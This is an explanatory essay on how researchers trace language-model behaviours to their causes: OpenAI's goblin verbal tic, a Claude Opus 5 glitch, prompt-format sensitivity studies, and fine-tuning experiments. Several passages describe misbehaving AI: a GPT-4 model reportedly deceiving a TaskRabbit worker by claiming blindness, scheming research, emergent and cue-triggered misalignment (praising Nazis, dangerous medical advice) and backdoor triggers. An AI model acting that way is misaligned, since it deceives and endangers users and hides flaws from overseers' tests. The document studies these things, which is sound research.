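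OpenAI then found a cause in the model's training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

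Comparing outputs for the same task is a good design because it rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both creatures and high scores. If creatures had no effect on the reward, outputs that mention them would score higher in about half the datasets. Whether chance could explain 76.2% depends on the number of datasets. The smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with higher scores for creatures in 16. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce 16 or more out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time, and the same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely.

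OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so the reward alone didn't explain the third of all mentions that came from other responses. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though from a much lower level without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behavior.

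The parallel rise fits that conclusion, but a second cause that acted on both conditions would look the same. OpenAI in fact describes something that could act that way, a feedback loop through reused outputs:

1. Training rewarded a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contained goblins.
3. The model therefore produced more outputs with goblins.
4. OpenAI reused model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample answers.
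5. A model trained on those examples became still more likely to mention goblins.

A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" were relevant. The most direct test of the explanation would be to train the same model again without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI doesn't report doing this, though researchers have since reproduced the habit in the laboratory.

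OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did. Retiring a personality removes its system prompt, which helps when the prompt triggers the behavior. But GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples were full of goblins, so it mentioned them even without that prompt. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's standing prompt to suppress the goblins.

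GPT-5.5 had no Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than someone who knew only the trigger would have predicted. The training cause explains this only in hindsight, because OpenAI found it after GPT-5.5's training had started. A proper prediction would be that goblins should become rarer in the next model trained on filtered data without the reward.

OpenAI reports no mechanism, and nobody has shown what happens inside the model when it uses a goblin in a metaphor, or whether goblins and pigeons share an internal representation. It is also unclear whether the instruction in Codex weakens the tendency or only blocks the word, in which case another creature might replace it. OpenAI decided what to change in training without knowing these things. Understanding the mechanism would matter more for finding other habits the same reward had encouraged, because the audit compared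 outputs by the creature words people had already noticed.

Outsiders could have done very little of this. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, reviewed what was known about such habits in models from eight developers, drawing on 28 public discussions and personal reviews. They decline to estimate how common any tic is, because nobody knows how many ordinary responses the people who complained also received. For the same reason, they could not have calculated OpenAI's 66.7% figure.

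### A message that Claude continued instead of answering

The forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) appeared in late July, soon after the release of Claude Opus 5. The poster had sent Claude a short message that introduced some text but ended at a punctuation mark before the text itself. Claude often replied with something that looked as if a user had sent it, such as an informal question or a transcript of text messages, instead of asking for the missing text.

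The poster first suspected that Claude was revealing other people's prompts, but later thought it more likely that Claude was acting like a *base model*, one without fine-tuning, and completing a message that looked unfinished. When the message named a kind of text, such as a story or a proof, Claude usually wrote that kind, which fits this explanation well. Claude also consistently attributed the text to the user when the poster asked about it. This fits too, but a model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence.

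Other readers tried to reproduce the effect, with very different results.

| Where they tried | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website | Low reasoning, with the option to skip reasoning and answer quickly | No effect |
| Claude.ai, apparently the same tester | A different dash, low or medium reasoning, without the quick answer | Worked about 70% of the time |
| Claude.ai, another tester | Memory of past conversations off, also in incognito mode | Never worked in more than 30 tries |
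| Anthropic's developer platform, the same tester | Low reasoning | Worked |
| OpenRouter, which passes requests on to providers | Reasoning off, default system prompt | Worked almost every time |

The conditions must have differed to produce the contrast between 70% and none, because if each try had a 70% chance of success, 30 failures in a row would have a probability of 0.3³⁰, or about 2 in 10 quadrillion. The comments suggest several possible differences. The dash has the most support, since a second reader also reported that the effect appeared after changing it. The successful tester in the table changed the dash and stopped using the quick answer at the same time, so that result alone can't separate their effects. The role of reasoning is less clear, because the effect failed for one person who skipped reasoning and was most reliable for another who had turned it off.

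The account may also matter. One commenter compared different accounts on the same subscription tier and concluded that some could not produce the effect, perhaps because Anthropic's servers handled their requests differently, which only Anthropic could check. Others reported that the message had worked on Claude.ai and then stopped.

Nicholls (2026), in *What Claude Saw Below*, generated several hundred of these responses. Many users couldn't get the effect with memory switched on, but Nicholls could. Nicholls's first attempt produced an ordinary reply saying that no text had arrived, and a retry with the identical message produced a biography of Nicholls's late father. From August 2, the effect no longer appeared reliably on Opus 5, though the older Opus 4.8 still showed it. Anthropic had made no public comment, so users couldn't tell whether the company had fixed the behavior deliberately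 or changed something else about the service.

Nicholls also gives good reasons to doubt that Claude was leaking private data. The supposed user messages were full of phrases Claude uses often, and many contained details of Nicholls's life, which the memory feature had supplied. No leak is needed to explain them, because models are trained on so many user messages that they can write new ones.

The most systematic tests appear in *I sent Claude Opus 5 …* (2026), a post on the personal blog Austin's Nerdy Things. The blogger studied a related trigger, a message containing only a scrap of document formatting. Claude ran the tests and drafted the analysis, and an OpenAI model reviewed it and rejected two of the findings. The tests used 649 requests sent through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 sent directly to Anthropic. Opus 5 often replied with an entire document, such as a short story or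 a technical specification. Replies to ten identical requests ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens.

One early theory was that the software around the model was at fault. Chat services wrap each message in a template that marks where the user's turn begins and ends, and part of the template might have been leaking into the replies. To test this, the blogger sent a document header that broke off partway through. The replies continued from exactly where it stopped, and Austin's Nerdy Things rejects the theory because no template could do this. But if the software failed to mark the end of the user's turn, the model would continue the user's text in the same way.

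Two other results are better evidence against a missing marker. A missing marker should have affected ordinary prose too, but when prose broke off mid-word, Opus 5 pointed out in 12 of 12 tries that the message seemed incomplete. The effect also appeared on both Amazon's and Anthropic's servers, so a fault in one company's software can't be the whole explanation. The model apparently learned to recognize the end of a turn partly from what the text looks like, but nobody outside Anthropic has been able to examine the model's internals to confirm this.

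The blogger also found a system prompt that seemed to turn the behavior off. On Anthropic's service, 7 to 10 of every 12 replies were documents when there was no system prompt, but 0 of 24 were when a one-line system prompt stated that Claude was chatting with a user through a messaging interface. With only a generic instruction to be a helpful assistant, 9 of 12 replies were documents. With only reasoning turned on, 10 of 12 were, but with both, 1 of 12 was. The trigger was therefore a combination of message and setting, which a tester who varied one condition at a time would have missed.

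Austin's Nerdy Things infers that ordinary chatbots are safe from the effect because they practically always have such a system prompt. That may be true of the message the blogger tested, but the forum users had produced their version of the effect on Claude.ai, which also has a system prompt. The two messages look like variants of one quirk and may well share a cause. Yet a system prompt reliably stopped the effect only for the blogger's message, so a user could not safely assume that it would also work for a reworded one.

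### The case against anecdotes

Much of what people concluded from the Opus 5 glitch rested on striking examples. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute criticize this kind of evidence in research on a more serious problem, *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

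The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers collected such moments without counting how often the apes signed nonsense, so they couldn't tell insight from luck. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. The field had been misled because people selected the best examples and had also partly produced them.

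Summerfield and colleagues find both faults in a well-known story about GPT-4, which reportedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and had to operate the website because the model couldn't browse. The prompts and the transcript are not public, so readers can't tell how much encouragement the model received. Careful researchers add caveats to such examples, but others often drop them when citing the work. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports an example also state how often the behavior occurred and under what circumstances, and compare it with a control condition.

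Selection and cueing could each explain much of what people took to be Claude's hidden preoccupations in the Opus 5 reports. Several commenters noticed that the responses dwelt on mental illness and flattery, and one inferred that the glitch was drawing on Claude's safety training. The poster replied that people were sharing the most shocking outputs, as the post itself had done. Nicholls also found that delusions were by far the most common theme, but Nicholls studies delusions linked to AI, and Claude's memory was full of that work. In the blogger's tests, where Claude had no memory to draw on, a different theme appeared, and 8.75% of the first lines in 160 early responses contained a word such as "cartographer".

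The goblin investigation is better supported because OpenAI knew how many responses came from each personality and compared outputs with and without creatures on the same tasks. However, readers can't check the figures because only OpenAI has the data.

### What closed systems keep out of reach

More careful testing would have helped the Opus 5 testers but would not have removed every obstacle. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that closed systems, meaning ones that take in text and return text through hidden steps, limit what anyone can conclude from them. They describe three obstacles.

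The provider may change the system between tests, a risk that Chauvin and colleagues monitored. On one test of recognizing prime numbers, the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Wu and colleagues report a more recent case, in which Xiaomi replaced one model with another under the same name on September 25, 2026.

Researchers also can't tell which component of the product caused a behavior. A chat service may combine a language model with a hidden system prompt, filters, memory and web search. Nicholls's responses plainly came from the model and the memory feature together. If some accounts really were immune, the reason may be how the service routed their requests rather than Claude Opus 5 itself.

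Finally, outside researchers lack the information they need to study a closed model directly. With the weights of Opus 5, they could measure the probability the model assigns to the user's turn being over, then change one dash and measure it again. They could also look for the internal computation that distinguishes the two cases. From text replies alone, they can only guess at the probability and the computation.

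Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed systems are good enough for existence proofs. They think evaluating or comparing these systems is possible only in principle, if researchers can overcome the relevant obstacles, and they rule out using them to study mechanisms. They advise reviewers to reject papers that don't address these problems.

This advice is sound for anyone who draws conclusions about language models from tests of a single closed product, but it seems too pessimistic about claims first developed on other models. The researcher who used gpt-oss to pick tokens that GPT-5 would misread was testing an explanation developed on open models, and the test on GPT-5 could have shown that it was wrong. Open weights don't guarantee an explanation either, as Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI had the weights, rewards and training data for its own models, but its account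 of the goblins still doesn't identify a mechanism.

### Why one good case can still be enough

Defenders of anecdotes reply that one well-documented case is enough to show that a behavior exists. If someone claims that a chatbot never confuses the user's turn with its own, a single genuine example refutes the claim, however rare the behavior is and whoever owns the model's weights. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study of deception whose researchers offered their one example as an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behavior was in practice.

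Summerfield and colleagues answer with a comparison from tennis. A player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out may be cheating or may have misjudged one ball, and only the player's record over many points can settle which. They are right that one case can't reveal a tendency. The defenders' reply still holds, though, because they claim only that the behavior has occurred. The TaskRabbit story has a different problem. Without a transcript, it is hard to say which parts of the deception were the model's, so the story doesn't clearly establish that the deception happened even once as people describe it.

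By this standard, the evidence that the Opus 5 glitch exists is strong. Several people produced it independently, some published links to whole conversations, and the blogger saved every raw response along with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. They documented that Opus 5 sometimes wrote text in the user's voice after an unfinished message, but not that it leaked private prompts, which was the more exciting claim and the one the forum poster had started from.

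One reproducible case is reason enough for Anthropic to look for the fault. A company with an application built on Claude needs to know how often its customers would run into the problem, and the forum's figures of 70% and zero don't help with that. It can measure this by sending unfinished messages through its own application, under its actual system prompt, and counting the replies in which Claude writes as the user. The count will apply to that application until the company or Anthropic changes something.

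## Experiments that change only the format or wording of a prompt

Users who investigated the Opus 5 glitch often changed several things at once. A controlled experiment changes only one feature of the prompt, such as its format or phrasing. Researchers take a task with known answers, write the prompt in several ways that mean the same to a human reader, and compare the model's scores. Apart from random variation between runs, any difference in score must come from the change, so researchers can identify a trigger with some confidence.

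The usual measure is the *format spread*, the gap between a model's best and worst score on one task across prompt formats with the same meaning. If m(p) is the score with format p, and researchers try the formats p_1 to p_n, the spread is

max_i m(p_i) − min_i m(p_i).

In this invented example, two models do the same task in three formats.

| Format | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Question: … Answer: … | 80% | 62% |
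| QUESTION - … ANSWER - … | 71% | 70% |
| question … answer … | 64% | 78% |
| Format spread | 16 points | 16 points |

Each model's score varies by 16 points across the three formats, but the best format for A is the worst for B. A tester who used only the first format would report that A is 18 points better, and one who used only the last would report that B is 14 points better. Repeating either test in the same format would not reveal that the ranking depends on the format. Averaged over the three formats, the models are nearly level, with A at 71.7% and B at 70%.

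The spread between the best and worst formats is hard to compare across experiments. It can't be negative, so random variation alone will usually make it larger than zero. It also tends to grow as researchers try more formats, since any new format may be the best or worst so far.

### Gaps of up to 76 points in early models

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a small grammar that generates prompt formats. A format consists of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar varies the separators, the spacing, the capitalization of the labels and the numbering of answer options, but never the words of the labels. They tested formats on 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks. Each prompt contained a few solved examples, which stayed the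 same and in the same order while the format changed.

The grammar allows too many formats to test them all fully, so Sclar and colleagues treated each format as a slot machine with an unknown payout. Their program, FormatSpread, tracks an estimate of each format's accuracy and the uncertainty of that estimate. In each round, it draws a random value for every format from the range that still seems plausible, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of questions, and updates the estimate. Promising formats therefore get more tests than poor ones. FormatSpread uses half its budget to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 answers, its estimate of the spread, the accuracy gap between the best and worst formats, was within 1 point of the true value. Dividing the same budget equally among the formats gave an estimate that was off by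 4 points.

With ten random formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. Sometimes a single punctuation mark was responsible. When sorting stereotypes into four types, a model got 4.3% right with a colon after the labels "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% right without the colons. Guessing would get about 25% right if the four types were equally common, so the colons may have pushed the model toward particular wrong answers instead of just making it less accurate.

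Larger models were also sensitive to format. In a search over 320 formats, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5 had a spread of 56 points on one task. The two medians come from different scoring methods, so they don't show that GPT-3.5 was more stable. All of these models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Whether a good format still works on another task or model

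Sclar and colleagues found little evidence that a prompt format that works well on one task will work well on other tasks, even within one model. On one task, prompts with labels in capital letters scored 10 points lower than prompts with lowercase labels. On another, prompts with labels in capitals scored 7 points higher than those with only the first letter capitalized. Across 31 tasks, capitalization never had a clear effect of its own when other features of the format also varied, while the choice of separator had a clear effect on 22% of tasks.

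They also tested whether small improvements add up. They started with a format, changed two features one at a time, and checked whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times. If the three scores were in random order, this would happen a third of the time. It happened 32.4% of the time on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on the others, so knowing that the first change helped did not help predict whether the next one would.

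A format's score on one model correlated only weakly with its score on another, so changing the format can reverse a comparison between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a second format about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so a researcher who tested only one of the two formats would have had good statistical grounds for wrongly concluding that one model was better in general.

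*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compares four broader layouts on OpenAI's models: plain text, Markdown (text with simple marks for headings and lists), and the data formats JSON and YAML. The table gives the best and worst layout for four of the paper's tests. The general knowledge test is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

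| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | JSON 59.7, Markdown 50.0 | Markdown 81.3, JSON 77.8 | Markdown 81.2, JSON 73.9 |
| Finding names in financial text | Plain 37.2, YAML 24.6 | YAML 53.2, plain 47.2 | YAML 53.8, plain 49.3 |
| Writing code | JSON 59.8, plain 40.2 | Plain 76.2, JSON 22.0 | Markdown 86.6, plain 82.9 |
| Translating C# code into Java | JSON 77.5, plain 68.8 | JSON 75.0, plain 67.9 | JSON 83.1, plain 68.1 |

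The first two rows show the pattern from the invented example in real models. In both, GPT-3.5's best layout was the worst for both GPT-4 models, and its worst layout was their best. In the last row, all three models did best with JSON and worst with plain text. The direction of an effect therefore sometimes carries over from one model to another, but someone who had seen only that row might have recommended JSON for writing code too, where it lowered GPT-4's score by 54 points.

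He and colleagues measured agreement between two models by listing the layouts that were statistically tied for best on each, then dividing the number of layouts on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap was above 0.7 for two versions of GPT-3.5 and often below 0.2 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The high overlap within GPT-3.5 is weak evidence that layouts will transfer when a developer releases a retrained model. He and colleagues chose the two versions because they differ in how much text they can take in, and their scores were almost identical on most tests.

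*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an early study by Mizrahi and colleagues that collected more than 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks. The study found that rewording a prompt can change both the models' scores and which model scores highest.

### Results for newer models

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of test on eight small open models and 52 tasks, then tried two much larger models on ten of the tasks. The average spread on those ten was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Seleznyov and colleagues conclude that larger models are substantially less sensitive to format, though the two large models still had spreads of up to 8 to 10 points on single tasks.

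In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) conclude nearly the opposite, that frontier models are about as sensitive to prompt changes as smaller open ones. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on six multiple-choice tests, using four groups of changes. Word-level changes include typos, split words and extra spaces. Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt. Additions include personas, emotional phrases and explanations. Paraphrases reword the question. In human and automated checks, 99.8% of the sampled changes kept all the information needed to answer. The table shows how many points scores fell under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six tests.

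| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The table largely resolves the disagreement, because it shows that whether larger models are more stable depends on what changes in the prompt. Padding lowered the smallest Llama model's score more than ten times as much as it lowered either commercial model's. Of the groups in the table, padding is the most like the separators and spacing that Seleznyov and colleagues varied. Typos and similar changes lowered all four models' scores by between 6.5 and 9.4 points, so size helped much less there.

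Even the two commercial models differ from each other. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score about 15 times as much as Claude Opus 4.5's, so a tester who had studied only Claude would have wrongly concluded that rewording is harmless. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may explain part of the gap. Letting Claude reason step by step made it more accurate but hardly more stable. Its average loss from the three most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

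Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. For each question, they recorded whether the model was right under each version of the prompt, and split the variance of these results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four versions of a prompt and another in two of the four. The variance across versions is 0 for the first question and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second, which averages to 0.125. The model is right 75% of the time overall, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The choice of version therefore accounts for 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds, of the variance.

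In the real data, this share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These are upper limits, because each version ran only once and some answers would have changed if the same prompt had been run again. A single change to the prompt also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Some of those models probably had nearly equal scores, so even a small effect could swap them.

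### How much of the sensitivity comes from rigid scoring

A score can fall because the model gives more wrong answers or because the scoring software fails to recognize right ones. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that the second problem explains much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier researchers reported. Scoring software often looks for an exact string, or compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options without letting it write an answer. Either method can mark a right answer wrong if a new format changes how the model expresses it.

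Hua and colleagues gave seven models twelve versions of each prompt and had another language model judge whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one. On a test of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when they scored it by comparing probabilities. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points with the language model as judge, so nearly all of the apparent sensitivity in this case came from the scoring. The judge made little difference on a mathematics test, where the usual scoring software could recognize equivalent expressions.

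Other experiments also show that scoring matters, but they differ on which method gives unstable results. Seleznyov and colleagues tested the same Gemma model on their 52 tasks and got a standard deviation of about 16 points when they required an exact match, but only 1.5 when they compared probabilities. Hua and colleagues got very unstable results when comparing probabilities. One possible reason for the difference is that Seleznyov and colleagues included two solved examples in each prompt, which show the model what an answer should look like, while Hua and colleagues deliberately varied how the prompt asked for the answer.

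Sclar and colleagues also compared scoring methods. A single change of format moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when answers were scored by exact matching, and in 11% when they were scored by comparing probabilities. The scoring method therefore accounts for about half of the large effects found with exact matching. Hua and colleagues would object that comparing probabilities also exaggerates sensitivity to format, and they may be right about some of the remaining cases, perhaps including the 76-point gap.

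However, Hua and colleagues' own data show sensitivity to the prompt that the scoring can't explain. They asked people to judge the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong across the twelve prompts. Whether the answer was right depended on the prompt for the other 27%, and for 48% of the questions on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They present the 73% as evidence that prompts have minimal impact. That is reasonable for the average score, because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but this offsetting doesn't help a user who asks one hard question.

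Part of the improvement in rankings on GPQA also comes from adding models to the comparison. The rank correlation between prompts rose from 0.15 to 0.90 with the new scoring, but the 0.90 includes three commercial models that the 0.15 leaves out. For the same four open models, the correlation rose only to 0.50.

The objection therefore explains many of the largest gaps, especially on easy multiple-choice tests. It seems less likely to explain the losses from typos in *Brittlebench*, since a typo in the question doesn't change the required answer format. Anyone who finds a large format effect should read some of the answers marked wrong before concluding that the model's ability changed.

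### Popular prompting tricks on average and on single questions

Much popular advice about prompts consists of phrases said to make models perform better. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, tested politeness on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with the 198 hardest GPQA questions. They began each prompt with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question", and asked each question 100 times per version.

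On average, politeness made little difference. The only statistically significant result was for GPT-4o mini, where the share of questions answered correctly in a majority of tries was 6.6 percentage points higher when the prompt said "Please". GPT-4o scored 4 points higher when the prompt was phrased as an order, but this difference could be chance.

The effects on single questions were large. GPT-4o's success rate differed between the two versions by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 in the opposite direction on another. Comparing 198 questions will produce some large differences by chance, but 17 of the 20 that Meincke and colleagues list would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for this. The correction assumes that the 100 tries were independent. They ran at temperature zero, where server load can cause much of the variation, so tries made close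 together may have given similar results.

A person who noticed the effect of politeness on one of these questions could have reported it as real and repeatable, but would have been wrong to extend it to other questions. Nobody has explained why "Please" helped with some questions and hurt with others, so nobody can predict which it will do with a new question. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) extends the test to several languages and models, and its title reflects the same point.

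Telling the model how to format its answer had a more consistent effect. When Meincke and colleagues removed that instruction, the share of questions the model got right in all 100 tries fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. The share it got right in a majority of tries hardly changed. The instruction mainly made the models answer more reliably, which matters most to users who cannot tolerate an occasional error.

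The choice of measure also matters for another common trick, telling the model that it is an expert. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that this improves alignment but lowers accuracy. Someone who tested only one of the two would have recommended or rejected expert personas too broadly.

If phrases can help for no apparent reason, a search should find useful prompts unrelated to the task. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) ran such a search in *Spurious Prompts*. A language model wrote 24 system prompts about tone, ritual or character, and a filter rejected any containing task-related words. The researchers tested the prompts on practice questions, had the language model write variations of the best five, and repeated this for three rounds. They then tested the winning prompt on new questions.

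With Qwen3.5-27B, the winning prompts averaged 73.2% over seven tests. The standard instruction to think step by step averaged 59.8%, and a program that optimizes prompts for each task averaged 68.0%. On the three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts came close to the best conventional method but didn't beat it. The main comparison has no run without a system prompt, so some of the advantage may exist because the conventional instructions lowered the model's scores.

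Batorski and colleagues also looked for one irrelevant prompt that would work for all seven tests. On Qwen3.5-27B, it did as well as a separate prompt for each test. On the other three models, it scored between 1.7 and 4.2 points lower on average. They report from further experiments that the prompts depend on the combination of model and test. A prompt found this way is therefore useful for the model and task it was selected on, but users have little reason to expect the same benefit elsewhere.

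### Reducing the sensitivity without knowing its cause

Users can partly protect themselves against format effects that nobody understands. Seleznyov and colleagues asked each question in several formats and took the most common answer. This reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, and it helped in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The method doesn't require knowing which format is best, only that different formats don't all lead to the same mistake. It takes several queries per question instead of one.

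Another method, Batch Calibration, corrects a model that chooses one answer too often. It calculates each answer's average log-probability over a batch of questions, then subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability on each question. This reduced the spread significantly on six of the eight small models. But the method assumes that each answer is correct about equally often. When Seleznyov and colleagues changed the data so that 90% of the questions had the same answer, Batch Calibration's performance fell more than that of the other methods.

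One plausible cause of the spread is that models see too few formats during training, in which case training them on more formats should reduce it. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned the eight models on examples in many formats, which made them more accurate but significantly reduced the spread for only one of them. This result counts against the simplest version of the explanation, but the fine-tuning was light, and more extensive training might still reduce the spread.

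Asking a model to choose its own prompt doesn't solve the problem either. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can write alternative versions of a prompt but can't judge which will work best.

There is good evidence that format and wording often affect results. Separate teams found such effects in models from several developers, on many tasks, and with various scoring methods, though the effects are often smaller in newer models. It is therefore reasonable to expect some sensitivity in an untested model. The evidence that any particular format or phrase is better is much weaker, because the direction of the effect changed between tasks, between models, and even between questions in one test. Most of these experiments measured only whether answers were correct, so they don't show how much wording affects a model's honesty or tendency to flatter.

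How much testing a user needs depends on who writes the prompts. Sclar and colleagues accept that a developer who always uses the same format can test only that format. A company whose customers write their own prompts should test a varied sample of them and report the range of scores. To predict the score on one new prompt, the company would need a prediction interval, which is wider than the confidence interval for the average score.

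## Fine-tuning experiments on personas and triggers

Changing the wording of a prompt can show what triggers a behavior in a finished model, but not how the model acquired it. Researchers can study this by creating the behavior themselves. They fine-tune a model on examples from a single context, such as requests for computer code, and then test it in contexts absent from the training data. They often also train a control model on data that differ in one respect. If only the first model's behavior changes, that difference is probably responsible.

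Researchers who create a behavior by fine-tuning know what training caused it, but they have to test its scope, and the results have surprised them several times.

### Insecure code and its controls

The best-known surprise is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident and published it in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and extends it. The original training data paired about 6,000 requests for Python code with answers containing security flaws that the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. After this training, GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

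Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had users request insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither seemed to make the model broadly misaligned. Because the second control contained the same flawed code, the code alone couldn't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depended on whether an answer implies malicious intent.

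The misalignment was broad but uneven. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers to the test questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. In another version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on number sequences, and it was misaligned mainly on questions formatted like its training data. They also trained models with a *backdoor*, a behavior meant to appear only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger.

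Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect with many kinds of data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each of these datasets made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. The team also found the effect in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in a reasoning model that was rewarded for wrong answers rather than trained on examples of them.

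Even harmless examples can have a similar effect. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), the training answers about gender equality were all appropriate in their own context. Training on them raised the rate of misaligned answers in a different context from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. The models applied behavior learned in one context to another where it was wrong.

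There is therefore good evidence that narrow training can have broad effects, but it is much harder to say how often those effects appear for a given question. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B after training on wrong career advice. Misalignment was most frequent on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training data, and less frequent on questions about worldview or everyday relationships.

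### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Developers can reduce emergent misalignment by mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, or by training the model on harmless examples afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained in these ways usually pass the standard tests, but some still misbehave when the prompt contains a cue from the bad training data. They call this *conditional misalignment*.

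| Training data | Cue added to the test prompt | Model | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes without fish | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
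| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | GPT-4o | about 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | Material for a class | GPT-4.1 | about 0% | 7.1% |

The first row comes from one pair of questions, and the others are averages over eight. The remedies helped, especially training on harmless chats afterwards, which left very little misalignment even with the cue. But a developer who ran only the standard questions would have concluded that all five models were safe.

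The last row is one of the two controls from the original study. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models trained on this dataset, and that result still holds with the standard questions. It fails for GPT-4.1 when the prompt mentions material for a class, though GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the same cue. The control is still a useful comparison for the main dataset because its effect is much weaker, but the claim that it doesn't cause misalignment was true only under the conditions originally tested.

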